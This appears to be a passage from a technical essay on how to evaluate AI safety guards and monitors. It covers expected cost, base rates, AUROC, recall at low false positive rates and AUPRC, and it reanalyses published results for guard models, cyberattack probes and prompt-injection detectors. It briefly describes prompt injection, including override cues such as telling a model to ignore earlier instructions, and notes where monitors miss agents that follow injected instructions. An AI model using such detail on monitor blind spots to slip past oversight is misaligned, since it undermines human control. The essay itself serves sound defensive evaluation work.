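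Suppose a guard is calibrated on a test set in which half the messages are harmful, and it gives a message a score of 0.90, or odds of 9 to 1 that the message is harmful. In traffic where only 1% of messages are harmful, the same message has odds of 9 to 99, or a probability of 8.3%. If missing a harmful message is ten times as bad as flagging a harmless one, an operator should flag this message in the test set but let it through in real traffic. The best threshold on the guard's original score rises from 0.09 in the test set to 0.91 in real traffic.

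### The 14 guard models at a 1% base rate

Recall and the false positive rate don't depend on the base rate as long as the kinds of messages stay the same, so we can apply the results from Harsh and colleagues to 100,000 hypothetical messages, 1,000 of them harmful. The table shows which option has the lowest expected cost at each cost ratio, both for this traffic and for the original test set.

| Cheapest option | Cost ratio, 1% harmful | Cost ratio, 54.7% harmful (test set) | Harmful messages caught, of 1,000 | Harmless messages flagged, of 99,000 |
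|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | below 26 | below 0.22 | 0 | 0 |
| ShieldGemma | 26 to 56 | 0.22 to 0.47 | 455 | 11,800 |
| DynaGuard | 56 to 59 | 0.47 to 0.50 | 666 | 23,600 |
| Granite Guardian | 59 to 71 | 0.50 to 0.60 | 688 | 24,900 |
| Nemotron Safety | 71 to 218 | 0.60 to 1.8 | 773 | 30,900 |
| Qwen Guard | 218 to 333 | 1.8 to 2.8 | 840 | 45,500 |
| Flag everything | above 333 | above 2.8 | 1,000 | 99,000 |

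Each boundary is the number of extra false alarms per extra catch. ShieldGemma causes about 11,800 false alarms to catch 455 harmful messages, or 26 per catch, so it beats having no guard only if a miss is worse than 26 false alarms. Moving from Nemotron to Qwen Guard catches 67 more harmful messages and flags about 14,600 more harmless ones, or 218 per extra catch. On the test set, the same move added 1.8 false alarms per extra catch. The number is higher here because there are about 120 times as many harmless messages per harmful one as in the test set.

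Harsh and colleagues rank Qwen Guard first because they consider a miss worse than a false alarm. On their own test set, Qwen Guard has the lowest expected cost only if a miss is between 1.8 and 2.8 times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is five times as bad, flagging everything has the lowest expected cost. At a 1% base rate, a miss would have to be between 218 and 333 times as bad for Qwen Guard to rank first. Believing that misses are worse is therefore not enough to justify the ranking.

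Nine of the 14 models never have the lowest expected cost, at any base rate or cost ratio. One of them is GPT-OSS Safeguard, even though it has the lowest false positive rate. Running ShieldGemma on a random 55% of messages and letting the rest through would catch the same 25% of harmful messages as GPT-OSS Safeguard and flag 6.5% of harmless ones instead of 7.2%, so this mixture would have a lower expected cost. The mixture's expected cost lies between that of ShieldGemma and that of no guard, so one of those two always does at least as well as the mixture. The argument doesn't require anyone to deploy the mixture, which attackers could exploit by trying again until they get through. Kramár and colleagues point out this weakness of random defences, and use the same method to analyse combinations of probes and language models.

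Some people prefer to work with precision. Marwah, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Is F1 Score Suboptimal for Cybersecurity Models?*, rewrote expected cost so that security teams could use it in place of F1:

Cost score = (1/P − 1) × R + k(1 − R)

This is the expected cost per harmful item, where one false alarm has a cost of 1. The team used it to choose thresholds on five security datasets. When misses and false alarms had different costs, these thresholds reduced the total cost of errors by an average of 49% compared with thresholds chosen by F1.

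The cost score has no separate term for the base rate, but it uses precision, which depends on the base rate. A precision measured on a balanced test set therefore gives the wrong score for real traffic. ShieldGemma's precision was 82% on the test set and would be under 4% at a 1% base rate. Using the 82% figure would give 0.1 false alarms per harmful message instead of 11.8.

### Why this table is not a buying guide

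The false positive rates are the least reliable numbers in the table, because many of the test's safe prompts may be close to the line between safe and unsafe. The rates can be far lower on ordinary traffic. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, for example, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 14% of short harmless questions about security but only 0.3% of short ordinary requests. If ShieldGemma's false positive rate in real use were 1% instead of 12%, with the same recall, it would start to beat having no guard at a cost ratio of about 2 instead of 26.

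Each model also has only one operating point here. If a guard outputs scores, users could adjust its threshold to suit the cost ratio, and it might then have the lowest expected cost at some ratios where another model now beats it.

The calculation also weights every miss equally. Elkan notes that misses often differ in cost. A bank that approves a fraudulent card payment loses the amount of the payment, so missing a larger one costs more. Harms from language models vary at least as much. Harsh and colleagues report recall separately for eight kinds of harm, and it varies widely. Llama Guard caught 81% of violent prompts but only 33% of all unsafe prompts.

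If the harmful 1% of messages were all violent, Llama Guard would have the lowest expected cost at cost ratios from about 14 to about 110, and MD-Judge from about 110 to several thousand. Neither appears in the table above. An operator who mainly worries about one type of harm should redo the calculation with recall for that type. This may not be possible for rare types, since the test had only 173 prompts about suicide and self-harm.

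### Always include "flag nothing" and "flag everything"

The first and last rows of the table are policies that ignore the content of the message. Comparisons of safety interventions usually leave such policies out, so a model that is worse than no guard can rank first. At a 1% base rate and a cost ratio of 10, GPT-OSS Safeguard has the lowest expected cost of the 14 models, at 0.146 per message, but the expected cost with no guard is 0.100. An evaluator who ranked only the models would recommend GPT-OSS Safeguard, which raises the expected cost by 46%.

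*Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) includes the check in its score by dividing a system's expected cost by that of the better of the two fixed policies. A score above 1 means the system is worse than always making the same decision. At a cost ratio of 10, GPT-OSS Safeguard scores 1.46, Nemotron 3.3 and Qwen Guard 4.7. At a cost ratio of 100, Nemotron scores 0.54, so its expected cost is 46% lower than that of the better fixed policy.

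A company can "flag everything" without blocking every message to a chatbot. It can decline to offer a feature, refuse a whole topic, or send every action of an agent to a human. If a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms and 1% of messages are harmful, none of these 14 guards is good enough, and one of those options would be better. An operator who finds that conclusion absurd probably doesn't believe a miss is that much worse than a false alarm, or expects a much lower false positive rate or base rate than the one in the calculation.

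### The weights behind the Gemini probe ranking

Kramár and colleagues are unusual in that they published their prices. They compared 16 ways to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, mostly probes, and ranked them by a weighted error. Miss rates have a weight of 5. False positive rates have a weight of 50 on ordinary traffic and 2 on "hard negatives", which are harmless security questions that look like attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a prompt telling it to act as a classifier, came first with 2.04%. The published error rates reproduce this figure:

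| Error type | Flash's rates on each test set | Mean | Weight | Mean × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses | 8.58%, 6.06%, 13.51%, 8.74%, 20.65% | 11.51% | 5 | 57.5 |
| False alarms on hard negatives | 14.09%, 19.67% | 16.88% | 2 | 33.8 |
| False alarms on ordinary traffic | 0.3%, 0.7% | 0.50% | 50 | 25.0 |

The last column adds up to 116.3, and dividing by the total weight of 57 gives 2.04%. The formula in the paper adds up the nine test sets separately, which would give 3.1%, so the team evidently averaged within each error type first. As a result, the 431 prompts from automated red teaming (attacks that another model wrote to get past the classifier) count for as much as the 17,108 prompts from known jailbreaks.

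The weights apply to error rates, so a weight ten times as large for false alarms on ordinary traffic doesn't mean that one false alarm is ten times as bad as one miss. In the expected cost formula, the miss rate is multiplied by b × C(miss), so the 5 already includes the rarity of attacks. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, weights of 5 and 50 mean that one miss is about 1,000 times as bad as one false alarm. If one in 100 is an attack, a miss is about 10 times as bad. The paper gives rarity as part of its reasoning but doesn't state a base rate, so readers can't work out the cost ratio.

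The ranking depends heavily on the weights. Swap the 5 and the 50, and a probe that ranked 15th of 16 comes first:

| | Mean miss rate | Mean false alarm rate, ordinary traffic | Weighted error, published weights | Weighted error, 5 and 50 swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.5% | 0.5% | 2.04% (1st) | 10.7% (4th) |
| MultiMax probe (attention-trained) | 3.2% | 22.9% | 21.93% (15th) | 6.3% (1st) |

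This swap is extreme, and it is slightly unfair because the team chose the probes' thresholds for the published weights and would have reset them for new ones. Flash answers only yes or no, so it has no threshold to reset, although Kramár and colleagues found that different prompts could trade some misses for false alarms. With reset thresholds, Flash would probably still lose first place, but it isn't clear which probe would take it.

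With the published thresholds and the other two weights fixed, Flash has the lowest weighted error for any miss weight from about 4 to about 90. The chosen weight of 5 is near the bottom of that range, and just below the range Gemini 2.5 Pro has the lowest weighted error instead.

The paper includes a real example of changing the weights and resetting the thresholds to match. In earlier work, the team gave misses a weight of 1, but they raised it to 5 because the lower weight seemed to produce very high miss rates. Under the old weights, reported in an appendix, Flash ranks eighth of 15, and a probe that ranks seventh in the main table comes first. That probe falsely flags 0.11% of short ordinary requests under the old weights, compared with 0.5% in the main table, but it misses 70% of the automated red-teaming prompts, compared with 51%.

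A third set of weights guided AlphaEvolve, a system that searched automatically for better probe designs. It minimised the largest of several weighted error rates, with weights of 200 for false alarms on short ordinary requests and 4 for misses, so wrongly flagging 2% of those requests counted as much as missing every attack. The team says it ran this search before settling on the final metric.

The do-nothing check helps here too. A system that never flags anything has a miss rate of 100% and no false alarms, so its weighted error is 5 × 100 / 57, or 8.8%. Two of the 16 methods do worse (21.9% and 38.1%), and a third, at 8.6%, barely does better. With the old weights, flagging nothing scores 1.9%, which beats five of the 15 methods. None of this affects the top of the ranking, but a reader who saw only that one probe had an error of 21.9% might not realize that flagging nothing would do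 better with the new weights.

### Accuracy, net benefit and the Brier score

Several familiar metrics are versions of expected cost. Accuracy is the case where both types of error count equally. At a 1% base rate, all 14 guard models score below having no guard, which is 99% accurate. The best of them, GPT-OSS Safeguard, would be 92% accurate.

Net benefit comes from medicine, where Vickers and Elkin introduced it in 2006 to compare diagnostic tests. It counts hits and subtracts false alarms, after dividing the false alarms by the cost ratio:

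Net benefit = bR − (1 − b)FPR / k

Net benefit equals b − (expected cost / k), so at any given cost ratio and base rate it ranks interventions in the same order as expected cost, but it is often easier to explain. In the same 100,000 messages, Nemotron catches about 773 harmful messages and raises 30,900 false alarms. At a cost ratio of 100, those false alarms are as bad as 309 misses, so Nemotron's net benefit is the same as catching 464 harmful messages with no false alarms. The corresponding figures are 384 for Qwen Guard, 337 for ShieldGemma and 10 for flagging everything. Having no guard always scores zero, so an intervention with a negative net benefit does more harm than good.

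The Brier score evaluates probabilities instead of decisions, by averaging the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. A harmful message with a score of 0.7 has a squared difference of 0.09. Flores and colleagues explain an old result that connects the Brier score to expected cost. If someone sets the best threshold for each possible pair of prices and averages the cost over all the pairs, the result is the Brier score, up to a constant factor. This average assumes that the false alarm's share of the two prices is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

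That average includes many cost ratios that no operator would choose. Half of it comes from cases where a false alarm is worse than a miss. At a 1% base rate, one of the 14 guards beats both fixed policies only when the cost ratio is between 26 and 333, a range that makes up 3.4% of the average. Log loss, another common score for probabilities, gives more weight to extreme cost ratios at both ends. For guards that output only "safe" or "unsafe", scored as 0 or 1, the Brier score equals the share of wrong answers, so it adds no information.

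Flores and colleagues propose averaging only over plausible thresholds. To do this, the evaluator moves any probability outside the plausible range to the nearest end of that range. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9 lead to the same decision if the threshold is certain to be below 0.1, so the difference between them shouldn't count.

They tried this on models that predict breast cancer, where guidelines disagree about how high a woman's risk should be before doctors offer a preventive drug. The recommended thresholds range from 1.66% to 3%, which correspond to cost ratios of about 59 and 32. One model, which the team had tuned for a threshold of 2%, had the worst ordinary Brier score of the four (0.0415, against 0.0263 for the others) but the best score when averaged over only the disputed range (0.000545, against 0.000662).

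### When nobody knows the cost ratio

Ranking guards by expected cost requires deciding how many blocked homework questions are as bad as one answered request for a bomb recipe. Nobody knows that number, and a precise-looking one can give a false sense of rigour. But other metrics also assume a ratio. Accuracy sets it at 1, and F1 sets it at a number that depends on the guard's performance. The operator also has to choose a threshold eventually, and that choice commits them to a trade-off whether or not they write it down.

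It is better to report the points where the winner changes, as in the table for the 14 guards. The evaluator doesn't need to know the cost ratio to make such a table, and readers who disagree about the ratio can all use it. A rough estimate is often enough, since the range can be wide as long as the winner doesn't change within it. For example, someone who is confident that 1% of messages are harmful, and that a miss is between 80 and 200 times as bad as a false alarm, can choose Nemotron over the other 13 without settling on an exact ratio.

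The same calculation can account for uncertainty about the base rate, because the ranking depends only on the cost ratio multiplied by the odds that a message is harmful, k × b / (1 − b). For these guards, using no guard ranks first until this product passes 0.26, when ShieldGemma takes first place. Nemotron ranks first between 0.72 and 2.2, and flagging everything ranks first above 3.4.

An operator might think that between 0.1% and 1% of messages are harmful and that the cost ratio is between 100 and 1,000. The product of the two is then anywhere from 0.1 to 10, which covers every row of the table. This operator can't tell from the test results which guard to buy, or whether to buy one at all. Measuring the base rate in a sample of real traffic would probably help more than testing another model.

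Averaging over the range, as the bounded Brier score does, gives a single winner even in this case. This is convenient if someone has to automate the choice, but it hides that the winner changes within the range and adds an assumption about how likely each value in the range is. A person making the decision learns more from the points where the winner changes.

Errors may not simply add up, because people can stop responding to alarms when too many are false. Expected cost ignores this by counting the ten-thousandth false alarm of the day as exactly as bad as the first. In Axelsson's example, a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 could mean 100 false alarms a day against two real intrusions. He expected that by then nobody would bother to respond to an alarm, so the security officer would miss the real intrusions too, whatever the detector's recall on paper. Where reviewers have limited time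 or patience, it makes more sense to fix the number of false alarms they can handle and rank systems by how much they catch within that limit.

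## Scores for the whole curve against recall at a low false positive rate

A monitor can have the highest recall at a low false positive rate and still have a lower AUROC than another monitor, because AUROC covers every threshold. This can happen when the two monitors' ROC curves cross.

### Two curves that cross

The table gives the recall of two invented monitors, D and E, at seven false positive rates. It also gives each monitor's AUROC, calculated by joining its points with straight lines.

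| False positive rate | Monitor D, recall | Monitor E, recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 20% | 50% |
| 5% | 55% | 62% |
| 10% | 75% | 68% |
| 20% | 90% | 75% |
| 50% | 98% | 88% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |
| **AUROC** | **0.908** | **0.843** |

D has the larger area under the curve, but E catches more harmful messages at every false positive rate below 7.5%, where the curves cross. With 1,000 harmful and 99,000 harmless messages, a 1% limit on the false positive rate allows 990 false alarms. Within that limit, E catches 500 harmful messages and D catches 200.

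E's large lead at false positive rates below 1% has little effect on AUROC because that range is only a hundredth of the chart's width. The lead adds 0.0015 to E's area relative to D's. D's lead between 20% and 50% is smaller in percentage points but adds 25 times as much to D's area (0.0375), even though few operators would ever block a fifth of their harmless traffic.

D is still the better choice for operators who consider a miss more than about 38 times as bad as a false alarm, assuming 1% of messages are harmful and each monitor uses its best threshold. Below that ratio, E has the lower expected loss.

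ROC curves often cross. Hand explains in *Measuring classifier performance* (2009) that people mostly compare systems of similar quality, often successive versions of the same one, so neither is likely to be better at every threshold. In a comparison he cites, only one of ten datasets had a classifier whose curve was highest throughout.

### The cost ratio behind a false positive limit

Recall at a fixed false positive rate is the answer to a problem that the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson studied in 1933: how to detect as much as possible while keeping false alarms under a limit. Gao writes the version for monitors roughly like this, where t is the threshold and α is the limit:

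maximise recall(t), subject to FPR(t) ≤ α

Lowering the threshold never reduces recall, so the best threshold is the lowest one that stays within the allowed false positive rate. Neyman and Pearson proved that no test has higher recall at the same false positive rate than one that ranks items by their likelihood ratio, which is an item's frequency among harmful items divided by its frequency among harmless ones. The slope of a monitor's ROC curve at a given threshold is the likelihood ratio for items with that score.

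An operator who sets a limit doesn't have to state a cost ratio, but the slope implies one. Suppose the operator lowers the threshold slightly, so that the false positive rate rises by a small amount x. Recall then rises by slope × x. Per message, the extra catches save k × b × slope × x, and the extra false alarms cost (1 − b) × x, where b is the base rate and k is the cost ratio. At the best threshold these are equal, so

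k = (1 − b) / (b × slope)

Hand derives the same condition from the score distributions. At a 1% base rate, (1 − b) / b is 99. Monitor D's curve has a slope of 20 just below the 1% limit and 8.75 just above it, so a 1% false positive rate gives the lowest expected loss if a miss is as bad as 5 to 11 false alarms. For Monitor E, the slopes are 50 and 3, so the range is 2 to 33.

A 5% limit is the best stopping point for D at cost ratios from 11 to 25, and for E at ratios from 33 to 83. These ranges don't overlap, so no single ratio makes 5% best for both monitors. This is fine if the limit is real, for example because reviewers can only read so many flags. But if 5% is just a round number chosen because false alarms are bad, the comparison weights misses more heavily for E than for D. Comparing expected costs at a stated ratio would then be more consistent.

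### Prompt-injection detectors

In a prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in text that a language model will read, hoping the model will follow them. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) tested whether detectors that do well on overall metrics also do well at low false positive rates.

Their simplest detector uses the frequency of words and word pairs, giving more weight to rarer ones. Another uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The team also fine-tuned two small language models, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, to label prompts. They wrote rules that give points for signs of an attack, such as telling the model to ignore earlier instructions or imitating a system message, and combined the rules with the other detectors.

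They trained the detectors on 694 prompts, chose thresholds on another 149 and tested on a further 149. They did this for three random splits of the same data and averaged the results. They also used three "shifted" tests with prompts from other sources, half of them harmful:

- **Broad:** 768 prompts, mixing harmful requests with ordinary instructions.
- **Lookalike:** 678 prompts, in which the harmless ones contain words typical of attacks.
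- **Standard:** 3,986 prompts from a public benchmark for prompt injection.

For macro-F1 (F1 averaged over the two classes), they used the threshold that had worked best on the validation prompts. For recall at false positive rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, they read the values off each test's own ROC curve, which doesn't show whether an operator could have found the thresholds for those rates in advance. In each pair below, the first detector has the higher macro-F1 and the second has the higher recall at a 1% false positive rate.

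| Test | Detector | Macro-F1 | AUROC | Recall at 1% FPR | Recall at 5% FPR | Recall at 10% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sources as training | RoBERTa | 0.954 | 0.982 | 55% | 96% | 98% |
| | DeBERTa | 0.935 | 0.986 | 74% | 94% | 97% |
| Same sources as training | Fusion model | 0.862 | 0.932 | 10% | 48% | 84% |
| | Embeddings | 0.830 | 0.933 | 51% | 71% | 86% |
| Broad | DeBERTa | 0.753 | 0.854 | 34% | 52% | 59% |
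| | RoBERTa + rules | 0.750 | 0.867 | 46% | 59% | 63% |
| Lookalike | Word frequencies | 0.808 | 0.923 | 23% | 54% | 75% |
| | DeBERTa | 0.731 | 0.878 | 35% | 60% | 64% |
| Standard | Embeddings + rules | 0.730 | 0.803 | 6% | 24% | 41% |
| | RoBERTa | 0.643 | 0.840 | 10% | 31% | 47% |

The fusion model, which combines several detectors' scores in uncertain cases, has a better macro-F1 than the plain embedding detector and almost the same AUROC. But at a 1% false positive rate it catches only 10% of attacks, while the embedding detector catches 51%. The 10% is a mean over three splits, and the published standard deviation is only possible if the fusion model caught no attacks on two of them and 31% on the third.

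The result for the first pair is less reliable. DeBERTa leads by 19 points at a 1% false positive rate but trails slightly at 5% and 10%. Each test split had only 40 harmless prompts, so one false alarm is a rate of 2.5%, and the 1% figures depend on where one or two harmless prompts happened to rank.

On the broad test, DeBERTa leads by 0.003 on macro-F1, but its score varied by about 0.04 between splits. RoBERTa with rules leads by 12 points on recall at a 1% false positive rate, with standard deviations under 3 points. It also leads on AUROC and at the other two false positive limits, so it looks like the better choice for this kind of traffic. The rules account for little of this lead, since RoBERTa alone catches 44%.

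On the lookalike test, the average curves cross much as D's and E's do. The word-frequency detector has the larger area under the curve and catches more at a 10% false positive rate, but DeBERTa catches more at 1% and 5%. DeBERTa's results varied widely between splits, with a standard deviation of 37 points at the 5% limit. It may have beaten the word-frequency detector at every false positive rate on two splits and failed badly on the third, in which case the averages could cross even if the curves for each split don't.

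AUROC gives the same ranking as recall at a 1% false positive rate in four of the five pairs. This isn't strong evidence in its favour, because these are pairs where macro-F1 and recall at 1% disagree. AUROC also gives almost no idea of how large the differences in recall are. The fusion model and the embeddings differ by 0.001 in AUROC and 40 points in recall. On the broad test, the differences are 0.013 and 12 points.

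Akinrele and Gowda suggest that poor calibration largely explains why some detectors' recall collapses at low false positive rates, though they note that they didn't measure calibration. This explanation doesn't fit, because recalibration changes the scores but not their order, and recall read off a ROC curve depends only on the order. These detectors must have ranked some harmless prompts above most of the attacks.

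Poorly placed thresholds explain some of the low macro-F1 scores better than poor ranking does, because the team fixed those thresholds before the shifted tests. On the standard test, RoBERTa ranks prompts better than the embedding detector with rules (an AUROC of 0.840 against 0.803) but has a much lower macro-F1.

### Training a monitor for the low end of the curve

If only low false positive rates matter, developers could train a monitor for those rates directly. Gao tried this with a probe that predicts whether a small Llama model will refuse a request before the model writes anything. The original training gave an AUROC of 0.934. The new training maximised only the area under the ROC curve between false positive rates of 0% and 10%.

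| Training | AUROC | Recall at the 10% setting | Actual false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.934 | 77.8% | 8.7% |
| Low end of the curve | 0.918 | 81.1% | 6.7% |

The retrained probe caught more and raised fewer false alarms at the 10% setting, even though its AUROC was lower. A developer choosing by AUROC would have kept the original probe, which was worse for this purpose. However, Gao had already seen the test results and calls the experiment exploratory. A separate version for a 5% limit failed, with recall falling from 71.9% to 57.4%, possibly because an objective confined to the top 5% uses very few harmless examples. The experiment shows that AUROC and recall at a useful threshold can move in opposite directions, but it doesn't establish a better way to train probes.

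AUROC can also rank monitors correctly while making an important difference between them look small. In another of Gao's tests, monitors had to recognise messages about high-stakes situations. A text-only monitor had an AUROC of 0.940, and one that also used the model's internal activations had 0.957. At the 5% setting, the first caught 38% of high-stakes messages and the second caught 64%, both with actual false positive rates below 1%.

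In Gao's most dramatic example, an AI agent has just read a document or other tool result containing a prompt injection, and the monitor predicts whether the agent will carry out the attacker's instructions. One version of the monitor had an AUROC of 0.92, but of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the instructions, it caught none at the 5% setting and four at the 10% setting.

This result is weaker evidence against AUROC than it seems. The monitor raised no false alarms at either setting, so the thresholds were stricter than the test required, and looser ones might have caught more. Gao also calculated the AUROC over individual attempts but the recall over cases of up to ten attempts, so the two numbers don't describe the same curve. Even so, someone who saw only the AUROC of 0.92 would not have known that the monitor, as configured, would catch nothing.

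### Hand's objection to AUROC

Crossing ROC curves were already a familiar problem in 2009, but Hand's main objection to AUROC is that, when people use it to judge decisions, it weighs false positives against missed detections differently for different systems.

When nobody knows the cost ratio, an evaluator can average the losses over many possible ratios, as the Brier score does, using the best threshold for each. Hand proved that one particular set of weights on those ratios turns this average into a simple function of AUROC. If the costs of a miss and a false alarm always add up to 1, and the curve bends the right way throughout, then

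average loss = 2b(1 − b)(1 − AUROC)

The problem is that those weights can differ between systems. The weight on each cost ratio is the share of all items that the system scores at the threshold best for that ratio, so it depends on how the system spreads its scores.

Monitors D and E show how large the effect can be. In both, the lowest-scoring band contains about half of all messages, which the monitor flags only when its false positive rate goes above 50%. At a 1% base rate, a threshold in that band is best for D when a miss is as bad as about 2,500 false alarms, and for E when it is as bad as about 410. AUROC therefore puts half its weight on a ratio of harms of about 2,500 for D and about 410 for E, even though the messages and the harms are the same. Hand compares this to measuring two people's heights with rulers whose units depend on the heights. F1 has a similar flaw, since the ratio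 it implies also depends on the monitor.

Hand proposed a replacement, the H measure, which uses the same weights for every system. The original default weights are symmetrical and concentrate on cases where the two errors are about equally bad. Only about 2% of the weight falls on cases where a miss is more than ten times as bad as a false alarm, so the default suits few safety interventions. Hand recommends that researchers who have views about the relative severity of the two errors use their own weights and also report the score under the default weights. Hand and Anagnostopoulos later proposed a different default in *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012).

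Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, replied that the inconsistency comes from Hand's assumption that users always choose the best threshold. Users may not know how to find it, and the best threshold on one dataset may not be the best on the next. Their alternative is a user who picks a random item from the data and uses its score as the threshold, whatever the costs turn out to be. If every split of importance between misses and false alarms is equally likely, then

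expected loss = (1 − AUROC) / 2 + 1/4

Here the weight given to each error includes the base rate. These assumed weights no longer depend on the system, so AUROC compares all systems on the same basis.

The reply answers the charge of incoherence, but it describes a user who ignores costs when setting the threshold. Such a user has an expected loss of 0.25 even with a system that ranks every harmful item above every harmless one. An operator who sets a 1% limit on false alarms behaves differently. Hand's practical advice to decide which costs are plausible and use the same ones for every system therefore still holds for choosing a monitor. Flach and colleagues offer a similar measure for users who do choose good thresholds, the area under a curve that plots the lowest achievable loss against the relative importance of the two errors.

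Neither side disputes that AUROC measures how well a system ranks items. Flores and colleagues see a use for it when an operator can act on only a fixed number of the highest-scoring items but doesn't yet know that number. This might happen when the size of a review team is undecided. Even then, if the operator knows the team will never review more than 2% of traffic, most of the area under the curve is irrelevant.

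### Partial AUROC

Partial AUROC counts only the area under the ROC curve up to a chosen false positive rate. Dividing that area by the width of the range gives the average recall within it. For false positive rates up to 10%, the average recall is 48.5% for Monitor D and 57.4% for Monitor E. If the range extends to 20%, D has the higher average, at 65.5% against 64.5%. The choice of upper limit therefore needs as much justification as the choice of a fixed false positive rate at which to measure recall.

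This score uses a stretch of the curve, so it depends less on the exact position of one threshold, but it gives equal weight to every false positive rate in the range. An operator with a hard limit of 10% on the false positive rate would normally work close to 10% and have little interest in the monitor's recall at 0.5%.

Flores and colleagues write that earlier measures that used part of the area under the curve had no clear interpretation in terms of decisions. They worked out an interpretation for the concordant partial AUC and found that this measure averages over thresholds using weights that come from the system's scores, so Hand's objection applies to it too.

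### AUPRC and rare harms

Researchers often recommend the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) when harmful items are rare. In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) searched over 1.5 million papers and found 424 that claim AUPRC is better than AUROC in such cases. Of these, 167 cite no source, and another 135 cite only papers that don't make the claim. McDermott and colleagues argue that the claim is wrong as a general rule.

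They show how the two areas differ by rewriting both. Use the score of each harmful item in turn as the threshold, and record the false positive rate and the share of all items flagged. Then

AUROC = 1 − average of FPR

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − b) × average of (FPR / share of items flagged)

The division makes false alarms near the top of the ranking count for more, because few items are flagged there. Suppose a detector ranks 100 harmful and 900 harmless messages, and a developer fixes one mistake by swapping a harmless message with the harmful one just below it. AUROC rises by 1/90,000 wherever the swap happens. AUPRC, calculated as the average of the precision at each harmful message, rises by 0.005 if the two messages were first and second. If they were 500th and 501st, and the harmful one was the 95th harmful message from the top, AUPRC rises by about 0.000004, less than a thousandth as much.

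McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice between AUROC and AUPRC should depend on the use, not on how rare positive cases are. They recommend AUROC for comparisons with no particular deployment in mind and for deployments where misses are especially harmful, since the threshold will probably be low. They recommend AUPRC when false positives do much more harm than misses and fairness between groups isn't a concern.

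For safety monitors, the second recommendation needs a qualification, because the rarity of harmful messages also affects the best threshold. Suppose one message in 10,000 is harmful and a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm. By the slope formula, the best threshold is where the ROC curve has a slope of about 100, so lowering the threshold is worthwhile only if each additional 0.01 percentage points of false positive rate catches at least another 1% of harmful messages. A ROC curve is that steep only at its far left. An operator who cares far more about misses than false alarms can therefore still need a high threshold, in which case mistakes near the top of the ranking matter most. AUPRC reflects performance there better than AUROC does, but recall at the relevant false positive rate measures it directly.

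The concern about fairness applies to mixed traffic as well as to groups of people. McDermott and colleagues proved that if one group has a low enough base rate and calibrated scores, the single correction that raises AUPRC the most will almost certainly involve only the other group. In a simulation with base rates of 5% and 1%, they repeatedly made random changes to the ranking and kept the best. Choosing by AUROC improved the ranking in both groups, while choosing by AUPRC improved it in the 5% group and made it worse in the 1% group. The effect was milder on four real datasets, and mixed where the groups had similar base rates. A company that tunes a guard on a mixture of hacking-forum prompts and ordinary customer messages could have the same problem, with AUPRC rising mainly because the guard gets better on the forum prompts.

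AUPRC also changes with the base rate, and this can change the winner. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest to detect early cancer in images of the oesophagus. The test set had 23,176 images without cancerous changes and 3,232 with them. The organisers also resampled it to have 100 normal images for each abnormal one, as in routine checks. Team IMSY had the highest AUPRC on the full test set, but team UT had the highest at the realistic base rate.

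The contest's main metric was precision at 90% recall, and IMSY came first on it at both base rates. This consistency is partly built into the metric, because at a fixed recall the system with fewer false alarms has higher precision at any base rate. IMSY's precision of 3.5% at the realistic base rate implies a false positive rate of roughly 25%. That would be far too high for a filter that blocks chatbot messages. But the organisers considered high recall essential for a tool that points doctors to suspicious images, so the useful part of the curve isn't always at low false positive rates.

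### Filters that only answer yes or no

None of these curve metrics works properly for a filter that doesn't reveal its scores. In their comparison of 19 guards, Kang and colleagues reported F1, recall and the false positive rate instead of AUPRC, partly because commercial filters such as Azure Content Safety and Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail gave them only decisions. They also doubted that the token probabilities of guards built on language models are calibrated. Poor calibration doesn't rule out AUROC, AUPRC or recall at a fixed false positive rate, because these need only the order of the scores.

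Some software will calculate an AUROC for a yes-or-no filter anyway, as in the ROC-AUC column of the 14-model test. It draws straight lines from the single operating point to the corners of the chart, so comparing the result with the area under a full curve is unfair. Suppose Filter F has a recall of 45% and a false positive rate of 2%. Its "AUROC" is 0.715 (the average of 45% and 98%), far below Monitor D's 0.908. Yet F catches 45% of harmful messages at that false positive rate, while D catches only 29%.

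It is fairer to set each scored monitor's threshold so that its false positive rate matches the filter's, and then compare recall. At 2%, Monitor E catches 53%, Filter F 45% and Monitor D 29%. If the operator's limit is 1%, Filter F cannot meet it because it has no threshold to adjust.

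## Setting a threshold that holds: small samples and changing traffic

Any comparison at a fixed false positive rate assumes that the threshold produces that rate, which is hard to check when the rate is low. With 40 harmless prompts, as in the smallest test by Akinrele and Gowda, "recall at a 1% false positive rate" meant recall with no false alarms.

A test with no false alarms doesn't prove that the true false alarm rate is below 1%. Suppose the threshold is set at the highest score among 40 harmless prompts. If a 41st harmless prompt arrives from the same source, each of the 41 is equally likely to have the highest score, so the new one has a 1 in 41 chance of causing a false alarm. On average, then, the true rate is about 2.4%.

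### How many harmless items are enough

If the true false positive rate is p, the chance of seeing no false alarms among n independent harmless items is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 40 items this chance is 5% when p is 7.2%, so seeing no false alarms only rules out rates above about 7%, with 95% confidence. The rule of three approximates this 95% upper limit as 3/n. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p.

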